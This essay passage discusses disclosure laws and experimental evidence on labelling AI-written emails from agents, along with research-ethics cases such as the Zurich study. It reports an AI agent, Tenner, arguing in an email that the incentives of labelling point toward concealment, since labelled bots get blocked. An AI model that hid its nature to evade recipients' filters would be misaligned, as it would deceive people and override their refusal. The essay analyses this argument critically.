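A university group that builds an agent only to study how people answer email from an AI could omit the label under the Act. Another exclusion covers testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a startup that tries out an unfinished sales agent on real shopkeepers could not rely on it.

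The Act's research exclusion doesn't override research ethics or data protection law. But it applies to studies like Zurich's, in which hidden AI authorship did the most damage. The Act leaves the protection of people in these studies to ethics committees, and Zurich's committee could only give advice.

The table applies these laws to an unlabelled thank-you email from an agent that can answer replies.

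| Law | When it requires disclosure | Does the thank-you email need a label? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot statute | To avoid liability for deception aimed at a sale or a vote | No |
| Maine | When a business's chatbot could pass for a human | No |
| Utah | Mainly when a consumer clearly asks | No |
| New York's companion law | When a system simulates a lasting relationship | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | When an AI system interacts directly with a person | Yes, unless an exclusion applies |

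### How labels change readers' reactions

Some experiments found that labelling a message as AI-written badly damages readers' opinion of the sender, while others found almost no effect.

The damage is clearest for personal messages. Molnar and Jiaqi Zhu showed AI-generated messages to more than 1,300 Americans in four groups. They told one group that a human had written the text, another that an AI had, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing. People who knew that an AI had written a message were much more likely to call the sender lazy or insincere. According to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, the first of the two experiments had 647 participants, and one of its messages was a thank-you email from a friend.

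*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests a reason. Participants read hypothetical messages that apologised or blamed someone, with or without an AI label. They saw the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. A thank-you note is valuable mainly because it shows that somebody feels grateful and took the trouble to write, so an AI label removes most of its value.

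*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. It also cites a finding that readers trust AI text less when they believe it is mixed with human text, as it is in an ordinary inbox.

Labels have had much less effect on how persuasive a text is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. This effect did not differ significantly whether the message was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled.

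Two studies of chatbots had similar results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The label didn't make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot either, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people and found that a basic AI disclosure changed none of their perceptions of the system. More explicit warnings that the chatbot tended to flatter users did reduce trust.

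These findings are consistent if a label matters most when readers don't already know that an AI wrote the message and when they care who did. Someone chatting with a chatbot probably knows what it is already, and an argument about policy is as good or bad whoever makes it. Someone who receives a letter of thanks, however, probably assumes a person wrote it and cares whether one did. Labelling should therefore do less harm to the clean-up agent's email asking the council which permit it needs than to a compliment.

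The closest evidence on unwanted contact comes from politics. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a planned campaign conversation. The study varied whether a human or an AI would conduct the conversation, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. In both countries, people found the AI version less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and trusted the organisation behind it less. They also expected less benefit from it and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. But the participants were judging a description and had not been contacted by the campaign.

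No experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI labels to real unsolicited emails from agents and counted the replies or complaints. Counting replies is practical, as *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) shows. It followed 16,880 real work emails from 121 employees and found that having an AI rewrite the tone didn't directly change how often recipients answered, but it did not test labels.

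Testing a label on strangers would impose the burden that the label is meant to reduce. Suppose 10% of people answer an unlabelled email, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would need about 435 people, so the agent would have to email about 870 strangers and hide from half of them that it is an AI.

### Does a label make unsolicited contact acceptable?

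Labelling an email as written by an AI prevents the recipient from being deceived about who is writing to them. The label does not necessarily make the email acceptable, even though the recipient knows what it is and can delete it.

Pike's reaction counts against this. The sender name, the signature and the notice all identified the sender as an AI, yet he wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. In his post, he attacked AI for harming the planet and society, and objected to a machine thanking him for simpler software. He didn't complain of deception. A clearer label might have directed his anger at Sage, but he still wouldn't have been glad to get the email.

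One programmer's fury doesn't show how all recipients react. Shevlin knew by the second paragraph that an AI had written the letter he was reading, and he answered it. The iLands emails to Sebo also came from agents that described themselves as such, but he still received the other 39. Whether a recipient welcomes an agent's message evidently depends on much besides the label, including how many others have arrived that week.

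A good label can still reduce the time an unwanted message takes up. If the subject line begins with "[AI agent]", a recipient can delete the email unopened or have a mail program set such messages aside. This answers part of the argument from attention, which depends on people having to look at a message to judge it. The notice in the email Pike received came below six paragraphs of praise, so it saved him almost no reading. Even with the best label, he would still receive an email he never asked for, so the operator still needs permission or a good reason to send it.

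In its email to Schneier, Tenner raised an objection to labelling, writing that websites had blocked it just as they would block a bot that hid what it was, so that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment". It is right about the incentives, and the same applies to email, since a label that informs recipients also lets filters block the message. But a person who filters out labelled mail has refused it. An operator who drops the label to get through is ignoring that refusal, and the prospect of more replies doesn't justify doing so.

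### When a label would spoil the study

The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They were probably right about that forum, whose members might have reacted very differently to comments they knew an AI had written. But experiments by Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people can still be persuaded by an argument labelled as AI-written. A study of volunteers who knew an AI had written the text could have answered a good part of the Zurich researchers' question.

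Labelling messages as AI-written ruins a study of whether people notice an AI without being told, but researchers rarely need to contact strangers to run one. Molnar and Zhu answered a version of the question with recruited participants and hypothetical emails, though people may be more alert in an experiment than with their own mail.

Researchers who have a good reason to withhold the label can tell participants afterwards, in a debriefing. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examined whether an AI could build the kind of trust that romance scammers exploit. After the conversations, participants read that one of their chat partners had been an AI, that an ethics board had approved the deception, and why the researchers had thought it necessary. They then rated how surprised they were and whether knowing would have changed their responses. The second question is particularly useful because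 it lets participants judge how much the missing label mattered.

Debriefing works much less well for strangers than for volunteers. It is a second message they didn't ask for, and it arrives after they have spent time on the first. If someone deleted the agent's email in five seconds, reading a page of explanation may take more of their time than the experiment did. Someone who wrote a long, personal reply is owed that explanation, with the operator's name and an offer to delete the reply, but they can't take back what they told a machine they believed was a person. An operator who needs to withhold the label should therefore write only to volunteers.
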